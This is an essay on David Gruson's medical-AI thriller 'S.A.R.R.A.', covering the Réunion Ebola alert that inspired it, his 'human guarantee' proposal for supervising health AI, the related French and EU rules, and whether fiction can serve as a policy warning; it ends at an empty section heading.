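# David Gruson's novel "S.A.R.R.A." and the use of fiction to warn about AI in health

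## What happens in "S.A.R.R.A.", and what real events lie behind it?

"S.A.R.R.A., une intelligence artificielle" is a French near-future thriller published in June 2018 by David Gruson, a former hospital director and government health adviser. In the story, set in Paris in 2025, the health authorities fear an epidemic of Ebola, a virus that causes an often fatal haemorrhagic fever, and call in an artificial intelligence system named S.A.R.R.A. A sequel follows the same system into 2026. Gruson drew on a real Ebola alert at a hospital he ran, and published the novel while campaigning for lasting human supervision of medical AI. His publisher presents the book as a contribution to that campaign.

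Le Quotidien du médecin, a newspaper for French doctors, described the plot in a notice that included remarks by Gruson. The only other descriptions are the publisher's blurbs, which booksellers and lending libraries reprint. The blurbs give the premise but little else and stop well before the ending, so they are poor evidence for what the story shows.

### The author

Gruson was 39 when the novel appeared and had spent most of his career in French health administration. Le Quotidien du médecin's *David Gruson, 36 ans, futur délégué général de la FHF* traces his career up to 2015. He trained at the national school of public health and at the École nationale d'administration, which trains France's senior civil servants, and earned a doctorate in health law. He began as a manager in the Paris public hospitals, then spent four years as a magistrate at the Cour des comptes, the state's audit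 court. From 2010 to 2012 he advised Prime Minister François Fillon on health, disability and care for people who cannot live independently. In April 2012 he took over the university hospital of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, and he was still running it when the Ebola alert came. The French Hospital Federation (FHF), which represents public hospitals, then chose him as its délégué général, or chief executive, from January 2016.

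Le Quotidien du médecin's *Crise à la FHF, le délégué général David Gruson contraint de démissionner* (2017) reported that he had been forced to resign from that post on 27 September 2017 and that the crisis appeared to be related to his earlier job on Réunion. The brief article did not specify the matter, and nothing in it points to the Ebola alert. Gruson's only public reaction at that point was a tweet saying that his honour had been cleared of insinuations about his probity.

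The novel followed less than nine months later. In the meantime, he had become involved with Ethik-IA, a group that proposes tools for regulating AI in health. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé* described the initiative as marking his return to the sector. The notice of the novel calls him an active member of the group, but a biography published by the CCNE, France's national consultative ethics committee, calls him its founder.

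He later moved into the digital health business. CESE's *David GRUSON (groupe Jouve)* (2020) listed him as health programme director of the Jouve group, a digital transformation company, by June 2020, when France's economic, social and environmental council questioned him about the data economy. In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, Gruson (2022) signed with the same title at Luminess, the Jouve group's name since 2021, and as co-founder of Ethik-IA. So for part of the time he was arguing for supervision of health AI, he also earned his living from the digitisation of health care. This is relevant when weighing his policy proposals, but it is no reason to discount the novel.

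### The book and its scenario

Beta Publisher released the 320-page novel on 19 June 2018 at 12.99 euros, with a preface by the surgeon Guy Vallancien. The publisher marketed it as the "first bioethical thriller" (*premier polar bioéthique*). An undated biography on the Servir Alumni site calls it the first bioethical thriller about AI in health, a narrower and more plausible claim. According to the trade listing for Gruson's *S.A.R.R.A. T1* (2024), a 284-page paperback followed in October 2024, a few weeks before the year in which the story is set.

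The novel's 2025 looks at first like the world its readers knew, but Le Quotidien du médecin's reviewer found that its duplicity emerges page by page. At the outset, the authorities in Paris face a risk of an Ebola epidemic and do not know how the contamination began. The blurb, as printed in BookBeat's *S.A.R.R.A*, says that every hypothesis is circulating, but names only biological terrorism. The uncertainty matters because the response depends on the cause. If a sick traveller brought the virus, the health services look for the people who met that person, but after a deliberate attack the state must also look for a culprit and prepare for a second release.

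Meanwhile the government, the army and the hospitals try to get organised without making the French public suspicious. Above all they want to keep the matter from the press and the social networks, whose appetite the reviewer calls insatiable. This secrecy makes the virus harder to contain, because a hospital cannot easily prepare for Ebola while hiding that it is doing so.

S.A.R.R.A. enters the story at this point, and the two sources describe its role differently. In the newspaper's account, it is software that the authorities call in as reinforcement, which would make it one more tool for the officials in charge. In the blurb, the authorities have given an artificial intelligence the job of finding a response to the epidemic risk, which would give the system the central role. Neither source explains whether S.A.R.R.A. forecasts the spread of the disease, assigns beds, recommends quarantines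 or manages what the public hears.

From here on, the newspaper describes the novel's atmosphere more than its plot. Many doctors, elected politicians, communications advisers and journalists appear and cross paths. An omniscient narrator lets them give themselves away before they recede from view. The reviewer found the narration quick and anxious, and thought it drew on the reader's growing doubt about where the virtual ends and reality begins, whether the human or the machine is manipulating the other, and eventually who anyone is.

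The reviewer raised manipulation as a question and did not answer it, and the question fits several different stories. S.A.R.R.A. might be steering the officials, the officials might be using S.A.R.R.A. as cover for choices they had already made, or somebody else might be feeding it false information. The notice and the blurb don't establish that the AI deceives its makers or seizes power, and they describe no step by which control passes from people to the system.

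The slogan on the 2024 listing, "Inévitable. Irréversible. Incontrôlable ?", is also ambiguous. Only the last word has a question mark, and all three could describe the epidemic as well as the software. The only thing the blurb explicitly describes as about to run out of control is a human system, the administrative, political and media "Machine".

Gruson seems to have wanted to keep both possibilities open. He told Le Quotidien du médecin that people find artificial intelligence either very worrying or reassuring, never neutral, and that he thought this polarity worth exploring. If S.A.R.R.A. had plainly been a villain from the start, the novel would have explored only the worry.

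### The sequels

The second novel, "S.A.R.R.A., une conscience artificielle", opens in March 2026. According to its blurb in the library catalogue entry for Gruson's *S,A,R,R,A* series, the Ebola epidemic is spreading, and Belgium and Germany have suffered heavily, as Paris did before them. Millions of Europeans have become refugees, and whether France should take them in is a major issue in its presidential election. A character named Mélusine forms strange ties with a Movement of Resistance against Robots, while S.A.R.R.A. uses every means it has to fight the emerging pandemic.

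This premise reveals a little about the first book. The threat of 2025 has become a real epidemic by 2026, so whatever response S.A.R.R.A. and the authorities found did not keep the virus within Paris. S.A.R.R.A. is still running despite this failure, apparently with wide resources. The blurb does not say whether anyone has tried to switch it off, what those resources are or who provided them. The resistance movement shows that machines have become a political issue in this world, with organised opponents.

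The sequel's exact publication date is unclear. The Servir Alumni biography describes it as just published, lists a May 2019 book among Gruson's earlier works, and still calls his employer Jouve, a name the group dropped in 2021. The sequel therefore came out between mid-2019 and 2021. The Covid-19 pandemic began during that period, so the novel's story of a virus crossing European borders, and the blurb's reference to an emerging pandemic, could be either speculation or based on real events.

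Hoopla's catalogue entry for the third title in the series, *Tuer Camus* (2022), describes a story set in occupied Paris on 11 November 1940. A student named Sarah unexpectedly visits Albert Camus, then a journalist at the newspaper Paris-Soir, at his hotel. Camus tells her of a crowd that has gathered at the place de l'Étoile in defiance of the Germans. During the night she reveals that her real mission is to save humanity from an extinction due in 2026. Her name sounds like that of the AI system, though the blurb draws no connection between them. The blurb states the series' underlying question more directly than the earlier ones did: is our freedom worth more than our survival?

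### The alert on Réunion

Gruson is open about the autobiographical element in the first novel. According to Le Quotidien du médecin, the book grew in large part out of a suspected Ebola case on Réunion at the end of 2014 and nearly a week of what the newspaper calls the "(non) gestion humaine" (human management, or the lack of it) of the resulting risk. It also grew out of his fascination with artificial intelligence and with what he calls the placing of reality "under algorithm".

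The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin covered the alert as it happened, in *Cas suspect d'Ebola à La Réunion*. The article cited the World Health Organization's 10 December count of 6,583 deaths among 18,188 people infected with Ebola in Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone. A pharmacist from Le Tampon, in the south of Réunion, had been on a humanitarian mission in Guinea until early December. She spent eight days in Paris and flew home overnight, landing on Friday 12 December. That day she developed a moderate fever, between 37.5 and 38.5 degrees. She knew the Ebola procedure and reported herself to the health authorities.

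An emergency crew in sealed suits collected her from her home and took her to Gruson's hospital in Saint-Denis, the only one on the island authorized to treat such patients. Le Quotidien du pharmacien's *Une pharmacienne de la Réunion pourrait avoir contracté le virus Ebola* (2014) adds that the hospital recalled staff to look after her and put her in a negative-pressure room, which keeps germs from drifting out. Her samples went to Lyon, in mainland France, because the only laboratory in the country authorized to run the test was there.

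At a press conference the prefect, Dominique Sorain, the French state's representative on the island, tried to calm people. He said that nothing showed the woman had Ebola, and that even if she did, she was not contagious, because patients pass on the virus only once they have severe symptoms. By that reasoning, she had put nobody at risk in Paris, on the plane or at home with her children. He promised the results for Monday. On Wednesday the prefecture announced that all the tests were negative, as Le Quotidien du médecin's *Cas suspect à La Réunion* reported, and the patient went home in good health. It was the island's first suspected case.

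On this evidence, the procedure worked. The patient raised the alarm herself, the hospital isolated her within the day, and officials spoke to the press quickly. The only visible slip is the two-day delay between the promised date and the announcement, which the reports do not explain. Gruson's harsher judgement must therefore rest on what he saw inside the hospital and the crisis meetings, but Le Quotidien du médecin gives no examples. He ran the hospital at the centre of the alert, so the human management he criticised was partly his own or that of people he dealt with every day.

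Some elements of the novel were still present that week. The patient had spent eight days in Paris before her fever began, so the prefect had to play down the possibility of an Ebola case in the capital. In the novel, that case occurs. On Réunion, officials reassured the public while staff worked in sealed suits. This was reasonable, since doctors must prepare for the worst before they have a diagnosis, but the novel's plot depends on the same split between public calm and private alarm. Gruson's major change was to have officials try to keep the case quiet, when the real ones told the public within a day or so.

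The alert also explains why the story starts where it does. People call on S.A.R.R.A. when they are already struggling with a virus whose origin they do not know and a secret they may not be able to keep. Their situation makes delegation, or letting an algorithm's output settle a decision, look sensible at the time. It also complicates the book's warning, because making the human managers look worse strengthens the case for handing the work to a machine.

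The week on Réunion suggests how strong that case can feel. For five days the prefect and the hospital had to act without knowing whether the woman was infected. Software could not have shortened the wait, which depended on a laboratory thousands of kilometres away, but it could have given them an estimate in the meantime. With nothing better, they would have had good reason to rely on it.

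## What does the novel ask about delegating health decisions, and what is Gruson's answer?

The novel's premise raises the question of who has the right to call in S.A.R.R.A. A minister, a prefect and a hospital director answer to different people and know different things. In an emergency, they are likely to give the system broad authority because they cannot yet tell what they will need. The mandate in the blurb, to find a response to the epidemic risk, puts no limit on that response.

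Someone must also be able to overrule the system before its output takes effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, French law let people in compulsory isolation appeal to a judge, who had 72 hours to rule. A ruling within that time could shorten a two-week isolation, but it would come too late for a patient whose ambulance had gone elsewhere on a system's advice.

If the response goes wrong, each party can blame another. The officials followed the best advice they had, the supplier only sold advice, and the hospital staff carried out instructions. A formal rule delegating the decisions would at least leave a document with a name on it. But if officials delegate by habit, keeping the power to refuse and never using it, a person appears in the file to have decided everything.

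The secrecy in the novel makes this worse. Officials hiding an epidemic risk can hardly publicise the software that helps them manage it, and people cannot contest the output of a system they don't know exists.

Epidemic control also sets one person's interest against everyone else's. A doctor works for the individual patient, whereas quarantine confines many people who turn out to be healthy to protect others. Societies accepted this long before computers. But anyone who imposes quarantine must decide how many healthy people to confine for each infected person caught, and a system designed to minimise infections has an answer built in, whether or not anybody discussed it.

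### A screening example

As an example that is not from the book, suppose that officials screen 10,000 travellers during an Ebola alert, and that one of them has the virus. Their AI system flags 99% of infected people (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of healthy people (its specificity). It will almost certainly flag the infected traveller, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 healthy ones. Only about 1% of the people it flags will therefore have the virus.

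They could quarantine everyone the system flags. Ebola can take up to 21 days to produce symptoms, so isolating one carrier would mean confining about 100 healthy people for three weeks each, or 2,100 days in total. Later travellers would also learn to hide a fever, which would be a serious loss because the alert on Réunion began with a patient who reported herself.

The alternative is to have a doctor sign off on each case. At 15 minutes per alert, 101 alerts take about 25 hours. Five doctors could finish in five hours if the hospitals could spare them and no more planes landed. Otherwise the doctors will shorten the reviews. They will also notice that the alerts are nearly always wrong, and may start signing forms while deciding very little. They may clear people by reflex, or they may confirm alerts by reflex because releasing the one carrier would end the doctor's career and confining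 a healthy traveller would not.

New evidence would help more than reanalyzing the same data. If everyone flagged took a second test that was equally accurate and whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, about two people would still be flagged, and one of them would probably be the carrier. The chance of missing the carrier would rise from 1% to about 2%. But someone has to arrange the second test before the crisis.

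An alert also becomes more likely to be correct as the epidemic grows. If 100 of the 10,000 travellers had the virus, the same system would raise 99 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so half would be right instead of one in a hundred. Officials could not use an assessment made before the epidemic to judge how far to trust an alert on a given day, which is a good reason to keep checking a system after its approval.

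### The human guarantee

Gruson's answer is what he calls the human guarantee (*garantie humaine*), the principle that people must supervise a health AI throughout its use, not only when it is approved. This supervision starts during design, when doctors and patients help decide what the system is for, which errors matter most and when a person must step in.

A human guarantee panel (*collège de garantie humaine*) of professionals and patient representatives periodically samples the system's outputs and judges each case afresh. Separately, a patient or professional who doubts a particular output can ask for a second human opinion. The panel reports the errors it finds to the system's operators and designers, who correct the system, restrict its use or withdraw it.

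In the screening example, a panel might discover that most false alarms came from travellers with malaria, which also causes fever. The designers could then add a malaria test to the procedure. A doctor clearing alerts one at a time might never see the pattern, and would have no power to change the procedure.

The CCNE took up the principle in its opinion 129, published in September 2018, three months after the novel. It recommended that Parliament write into law a guarantee of human supervision for every use of digital technology in health. It also recommended that anyone who wished be able to reach a person at any time who could explain their care. To put this into practice, the committee proposed regular targeted and random checks of the options that decision-support software recommends, and a second medical opinion from a human on request. The World Health Organization adopted the idea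 in 2021, under the name "human warranty", in its guidance on the ethics of AI for health.

French law adopted less of it. Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 created article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, which covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from massive data. A professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure that the patient knows about it and is told of any resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data that the device used and to its results, and designers must make sure that users can understand how it works. France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS, 2026), tells patients more simply that professionals must inform them when using AI in their care.

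Supporters of the human guarantee read article 17 generously when they regard it as the guarantee's entry into French law. The article gives patients and doctors the information needed to start supervision, but leaves the supervision itself to others. It does not contain the phrase "human guarantee", create a panel, require sampling or give a right to a second opinion.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes further on this point. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The Act still differs from Gruson's scheme because another article makes the provider monitor the system once it is on the market. A manufacturer therefore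 largely checks its own product, whereas Gruson wants professionals and patients to do some of the checking.

The duty in article 14 of the AI Act did not yet cover a hospital's AI medical devices in December 2026. HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'IA en contexte de soins* (2025) lists the Act beside the EU regulations on medical devices and notes that it takes effect in stages. The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to a list of sensitive uses from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

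### When the user is a government

These rules fit a radiologist with a patient far better than they fit the authorities in the novel. Article L. 4001-3 applies to a health professional who chooses to use a medical device for an act of care. A government that asks software how to contain an epidemic is not a health professional, and the software may not be a medical device. Closing a district is not an act of care for any particular person, so it is unclear who would hold the patient's right to know.

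Other law fills part of the gap. On 12 June 2018, a week before the novel came out, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, held that a public authority may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that rest only on automated processing and seriously affect a person, although a state can authorise exceptions with safeguards. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another party relies heavily on it. That ruling covers some delegation by habit. If an official confines whomever the system flags, the restriction might apply even though the official signs the order.

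The AI Act would also cover the screening example. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk posed by a person entering a member state, and systems for emergency patient triage. A quarantined traveller could therefore invoke several rules.

A resident of a closed district would have fewer. Software that forecasts an outbreak and recommends where to put checkpoints does not assess individual people, and it does not clearly match anything on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the novel, the army is involved and bioterrorism is one hypothesis, so a government in that position could argue for the exemption.

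The human guarantee could in principle extend to this case, because a panel can examine recommendations to a minister as well as advice to a doctor. But the panel would need different members, including epidemiologists and probably parliamentarians, and access to secret files. It would also have to work much faster. A panel that meets every few months can improve the next response but cannot stop a bad order during a five-day alert. To stop one, somebody in the crisis room needs the authority to refuse the system's advice and enough independent information to know when to do so.

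### Positive regulation

Gruson set out his wider policy in an essay, "La Machine, le médecin et moi", in October 2018. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the book covers the gains he expects from AI and robots in public health and metabolic disease, the changes in medical jobs, and then the dangers of having no clear rules. He thought technology was advancing faster than society's ability to regulate it. He also thought France lagged behind the American and Chinese technology giants in its scientific projects and had barely begun to think about the legal and ethical questions.

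Gruson's proposed remedy was positive regulation (*régulation positive*), meaning rules that let health AI spread under supervision rather than block it. He argued for it partly on commercial grounds. France would gain a significant advantage in certain niches of a fiercely competitive international market if it could offer medically effective and ethically responsible systems. Otherwise, he feared, it would soon have to accept systems designed elsewhere.

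This fear explains why Gruson does not want to keep AI out of hospitals, even though his novel warns about it. In his view, a ban would fail because French patients and doctors would end up with the technology anyway. People in other countries would have decided how it works, including how many false alarms to accept for each infected person found.

The argument is weaker than it looks on oversight, because French and European rules bind foreign suppliers that sell in France, and a French panel can sample a foreign system's outputs as easily as a domestic one's. The system's origin matters when a flaw needs correcting. A company that sells the same product in many countries has little reason to change it because a panel in Lyon has found a flaw, unless French hospitals can credibly threaten to stop buying it.

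### The doctor as a signature

All this assumes that the people assigned to supervise a machine do so. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 21).

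The trial was small, it used written cases rather than patients, and real systems are not wrong half the time. However, doctors who rarely meet an error also have less reason to look for one. The result raises the most doubt about the common proposal to solve the problem with training, because the doctors in the trial had just received some.

French patients have described something similar. *Plaidoyer IA dans les soins* (2024), from France Assos Santé, the national federation of patients' associations, records the views of patient representatives who met in Corte, Corsica. They knew of complaints from patients whose undiagnosed spinal fractures had led to late treatment and severe pain. AI seemed to them less reliable at detecting these fractures, and they urged radiologists to double their checks. Their testimony does not establish that software caused the missed diagnoses, but it describes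 the situation in which a human check matters most, where a tool performs well on most fractures and badly on one kind.

Time pressure makes careful checking even harder. In autumn 2026 the Union française pour une médecine libre (UFML-S), a union of self-employed doctors, attacked the British telemedicine group Health Hero in a press release. Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026), published on 2 November, quoted the release's figures of 50 patients an hour and 72 seconds per patient, and its claim that the patient becomes a line of code and the doctor a signature. At 72 seconds each, the 101 alerts in the screening example would take two hours instead of 25. A manager would call this an efficiency gain, and the records would still show that a doctor had approved every case.

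HealthHero describes the same division of labour more favourably. It says AI assistants take over the time-consuming steps of a consultation, such as collecting the medical history through a guided questionnaire, so clinicians can spend their time on the clinically critical steps. Patient and clinician need not be present at the same time. For a repeat prescription, 72 seconds with a well-prepared file may be enough. But the clinician depends on the AI's questionnaire to find out which cases are not simple. Although the union has an interest in protecting its members' work, this objection does not depend on its motives.

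Reviewing a sample of cases partly addresses this problem. A panel with no patients waiting can spend an hour on one file and compare what the system proposed with what the doctor did. If the panel judges that 5% of the proposals were wrong and finds that doctors changed almost none of those, it has evidence that doctors are signing without really checking. It could also insert test cases with known errors, much as the trial did, and count how many the doctors catch. If doctors are missing errors, the remedy would be fewer patients per hour or a better display, rather than another reminder to be vigilant.

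Random sampling is likely to miss rare errors. If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample will contain an error only about 6% of the time, and the panel would need about 3,000 files to reach 95%. The panel would almost certainly never see the file of the one Ebola carrier whom the screening system wrongly cleared. Targeted checks help, such as a review of every cleared traveller who later fell ill, but they come after the harm. Sampling also doesn't help the patient whose 72 seconds went wrong. That patient needs the second opinion, and has to know that AI was involved to think of asking for one.

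The French authorities have since made the rules for everyday care more detailed. According to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), HAS added criteria on AI to its certification of hospitals and then set up a working group with the CNIL, the data protection authority. The group put a draft guide out for consultation from 5 March to 16 April 2026. The draft included sheets on automated decisions and human control, keeping a record of use, and monitoring performance (CNIL, 2026). The two bodies adopted the final text on 18 November (Frapin, 2026, in *IA en santé*) and published it on 27 November.

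Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, describes eleven sheets that run from governance to the retirement of a system. They apply to AI used in care whether or not it is a medical device, which is a wider scope than that of article L. 4001-3. Human supervision is central to the guide, and professionals keep their duties and responsibilities when they use AI. The guide creates no new obligations and sets no general requirement of specific consent for AI, though it recommends asking patients to agree to audio or video recording. Smaller organisations that cannot test a system themselves can draw on published studies or partnerships with other institutions.

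The main rule for that doctor, and the one the union's complaint puts in doubt, is to validate every decision made with an AI tool's help. *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux* (Loupia, 2026) summarises this duty for self-employed doctors, who must also check that the tool carries the CE mark of conformity with EU rules and learn to use it. How well this case-by-case sign-off works depends on the time allowed for it. The sheets on records and performance come closer to Gruson's idea, because a practice or hospital that logs both the system's proposal and the doctor's decision has the material a panel would need. HAS had already moved in this direction in October 2025, when it published a short guide to generative AI asking professionals to check outputs and reassess their quality over time, as summarised in AP-HP's *HAS, guide "Premières clefs d'usage de l'IA générative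 en santé"* (2025).

Some products leave no decision for a doctor to validate. *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (What's Up Doc, 4 December 2026) reported that Doctolib, the French medical booking platform, planned within months to launch an assistant that would answer patients' health questions directly. The UFML-S warned that such tools would gradually replace doctors. If the assistant replies without a doctor's approval, a professional may see what it told the patient only in a later review of sampled conversations.

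## How did Gruson use the novel in public debate, and does fiction work as a warning?

Gruson had other ways to be heard, since he had worked in government and was already publishing proposals through Ethik-IA before the novel came out. He turned to fiction because of the split he had described to Le Quotidien du Médecin between people whom AI worries and people whom it reassures. Neither group makes a good audience for a policy paper on supervision, because reassured readers see no need for it and frightened ones may doubt that it would work. A thriller can at least unsettle the reassured readers and give the frightened ones a more specific danger to fear than AI in general.

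The publisher gave a more public-spirited reason in its blurb for Gruson's novel, which promises "chilling realism" (*réalisme glaçant*) in the service of Ethik-IA's civic campaign. A frightening book is an odd choice for that campaign, because a badly scared reader may want hospitals to keep AI out, and Gruson wanted nearly the reverse. In July 2024, as Hospitalia reported, Ethik-IA and the think tank Terra Nova were still pressing the public authorities to act faster on health AI. Published plot descriptions mention neither a panel nor a second opinion, so readers probably had to learn about such remedies elsewhere.

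### The year of the bioethics debate

In January 2018, as France prepared to revise its bioethics law, the CCNE opened the États généraux de la bioéthique, a national public consultation that covered AI in health, among other themes. Ethik-IA joined in at once. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d’Ethik A* (2018) reported on 25 January that the group wanted doctors to tell patients when an algorithm helped with a diagnosis. The group was also working with the French telemedicine society on "human guarantee telemedicine", presumably a way to get a remote second opinion from a human doctor.

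The novel came out in June, too late to affect what the public told the CCNE. The regional debates and the online consultation had closed, and the committee had published its summary of them earlier that month. But it had not yet issued its opinion, and Parliament had not begun to debate a bill. The launch reached the kind of people who would write the opinion and the bill. Hospitalia, a hospital trade magazine, announced the book two weeks before it went on sale.

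Gruson made his case to Parliament as an academic and campaigner. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018) records that its bioethics mission heard him on 23 October with two Ethik-IA colleagues, Judith Mehl and Domitille Bordet. The heading lists his posts at Sciences Po and the Paris-Descartes medical faculty and his role as founder of Ethik-IA, but does not mention the novel. His policy essay came out the same month, and Le Quotidien du Médecin opened its article on the essay by reminding readers of "S.A.R.R.A.". The novel seems to have made Gruson easier to recognise, while he put forward his proposals through conventional means such as the hearing and the essay.

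A 2019 profile in Paroles d'élus, a magazine for elected officials, suggests why he might have wanted both. It described Ethik-IA as a network convinced that modernising the health system requires teaching (*une œuvre de pédagogie*) in public debate. The group also hoped to show that ethics could be regulated without resorting to law, which is in tension with its efforts to influence a bioethics bill. But if part of the regulation has to come from the habits of doctors and managers, a legal clause won't be enough, because somebody must also change how they picture the problem.

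### A real epidemic

Covid-19 gave Gruson an obvious chance to point to his novel, but he did not mention it in his answer for *Covid-19, les leçons à mi-parcours*, in which Le Quotidien du Médecin asked ten experts about the lessons of the crisis so far. He warned against drawing long-range conclusions and said that crisis management was still essentially human, with carers sometimes having only rudimentary resources. He added that AI had helped to detect outbreaks early in Asia and the United States and to diagnose Covid-19 from lung images, but that its use was disorganised and varied from country to country.

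Gruson's main concern was the tracking of personal data to slow the virus and manage the end of lockdown. Tools existed in China and South Korea, though some might breach European data protection law. He again feared systems designed elsewhere, which he called the greatest risk. He accepted tracking if people volunteered, patients knew about the data processing, and a human guarantee panel supervised the technology. He was applying his principle to a government turning to software during an epidemic, a situation close to the plot of his novel.

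The software was much less impressive than S.A.R.R.A. In *Intelligence artificielle et Covid-19, ou les limites du « solutionnisme technologique »*, Brault (2022) recalled that many scientists and politicians had seen AI and big data as the ultimate solution from the start of the pandemic. After more than two years and some fifteen million deaths, AI had not delivered the promised results, and Brault, who teaches the history and philosophy of science, argued that it could not have done so.

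This counts both for and against the novel. Gruson correctly foresaw how strongly officials would want a machine to rescue them. But a story about a formidable system does little to prepare an official whose system is mediocre. That official needs to ask whether the tool works at all, which is a less dramatic question than who is manipulating whom. Brault was judging the tools of 2020 to 2022, and AI has become far more capable since, so the danger in the novel is now less remote.

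### The company it kept

The novel's most notable coverage in a scientific journal was *Un genre nouveau, le polar éthique ?*, a two-page article from SPHERE, a research unit in the history and philosophy of science. It appeared in January 2019 in the forum pages of médecine/sciences, a review published with France's medical research institute, Inserm. The title rephrases the publisher's claim about a new kind of thriller as a question.

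Besides "S.A.R.R.A.", the article's references include three novels about epidemics and no others about AI. Paule Constant's "Des chauves-souris, des singes et des hommes" and Véronique Tadjo's "En compagnie des hommes" are both about Ebola and draw on the style of oral tales. The third, "Babel Epidemic", was published under the pseudonym Sybile Vardin. Le Quotidien du Médecin identified the author as Sylvie Briand, who directed the World Health Organization's department for pandemics and epidemics.

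Briand's book is the closest comparison, because she too was an official writing about her own job. She wrote it before the West African Ebola epidemic, though it came out during the crisis. In the book, a region of central Africa suffers a series of strange deaths, but the world mobilises only after an expatriate dies. The disease proves to be Marburg, a haemorrhagic fever like Ebola. Local people and the foreigners who come to help them struggle to understand each other, a failure Briand could have met at work and could show without inventing any technology. Gruson's scenes of official secrecy and confusion have a similar basis in his week on Réunion, but his invented AI, S.A.R.R.A., does not, so the novel is stronger testimony about how officials behave in a crisis than about AI.

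### Rehearsing what nobody can calculate

People who prepare for epidemics also use fiction. Keck (2015), in *Ebola, entre science et fiction*, linked this practice to catastrophic epidemics whose probability nobody can calculate. Insurers can price house fires because there are many past fires to count, but planners have no such record for Ebola in Paris, so they have to imagine a sequence of events and see where the arrangements fail. The French "Red Team" initiative, which brought novelists and scriptwriters together with scientific and military experts to imagine threats to the country, worked on the same principle.

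A plan assigns the announcement of an outbreak to the prefect. A novel can add details that the plan usually omits, because the novelist has to decide what the prefect knows at that moment, whom he fears and what he leaves unsaid. Maria Cabral, who teaches literature in Lisbon, and Marie-France Mamzer, who teaches medical ethics in Paris, wrote a book that offers carers literary texts as a "virtual laboratory" for ethical reflection. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un laboratoire virtuel pour la réflexion éthique*, Mamzer explained that literature presents complex situations from a subjective angle, which echoes the emotions a carer may feel.

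Morgan (2021) made a related argument in *New ways*, a survey of two centuries of pandemic science fiction. Morgan argued that fiction resembled the Covid-19 crisis in places because writers had anticipated the social structures that produce such events, not because they had predicted the crisis. By that standard, the novel is useful if ministers under pressure really do hide bad news and turn to software in desperation, and it hardly matters whether Ebola reached Paris in 2025.

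Reading is, however, a weaker form of rehearsal than a drill. A drill makes a hospital director choose and learn soon afterwards if the choice was bad, while a reader watches a character choose, with consequences the novelist has already fixed. "S.A.R.R.A." could still prompt a director to ask who in the hospital has the authority to refuse a system's advice at three in the morning. Answering that question takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the plot is very unlikely.

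### What a plot cannot show

Readers absorbed in a plot can find it hard to sense how unlikely it is. Suppose that Ebola reaches Paris, the government hides it, officials hand the response to software, and nobody overrules the software when it errs. To use invented numbers, if each step has a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a one in 10,000 chance. Each detail a novelist adds makes the story easier to picture but less probable. The wider danger is more likely than any one plot, since officials could come to depend on software in many other ways, but readers can't estimate its likelihood from the novel. As Keck points out, planners turn to fiction where they have no probabilities, but this also leaves them with nothing to correct the impression a vivid story makes.

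Thrillers also exaggerate in predictable ways. The influenza in Stephen King's "The Stand" kills 99.4% of the people it infects, and Morgan recounts that in 2020 King felt he had to tell followers that Covid-19 was nowhere near as serious. Epidemic novels tend to get the masks and closures right, but family doctors hardly appear in them. A novelist writing a thriller about medical AI has similar reason to leave out routine practice, such as a tired doctor accepting the software's suggestion for the fortieth time that day.

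Readers may also take the wrong warning from a story. Morgan found it hard not to connect the renewed success of Dean Koontz's "The Eyes of Darkness", in which a Chinese weapon is named after Wuhan, with the evidence-free claims that Covid-19 was an escaped bioweapon. E-book sales of the novel rose by more than 3,000% in three weeks in 2020. The weapon was Soviet in the original 1981 edition and Koontz made it Chinese later, so the novel didn't predict the pandemic. Morgan's connection is a literary critic's judgement, and sales don't show what buyers came to believe. It should still worry anyone using "S.A.R.R.A." to teach, because bioterrorism is also among the explanations that circulate in Gruson's Paris.

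Fiction sometimes influences government policy. Ronald Reagan watched the film "WarGames" in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could really break into the military's computers. The answer was alarming, and a presidential directive on computer security followed in 1984. But the film also warns about delegation, because its trouble starts when some missile officers fail to turn their keys in a drill and their superiors give the job to a computer. The directive dealt with intruders rather than that problem. People remember this case because a president saw the film, but no one keeps track of the thrillers that ministers enjoyed without acting on them.

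People may also turn to cautionary fiction too late. Steven Soderbergh's pandemic film "Contagion" came out in 2011, and Morgan reports that it ranked 270th in Warner Bros.' back catalogue before jumping to second by March 2020. By then the epidemic had begun, so the film could help viewers make sense of events but could no longer warn them. To find out whether "S.A.R.R.A." changed readers' views of medical AI, someone would need to survey them before and after they read it, and nobody appears to have done so.

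### Freedom by microchip

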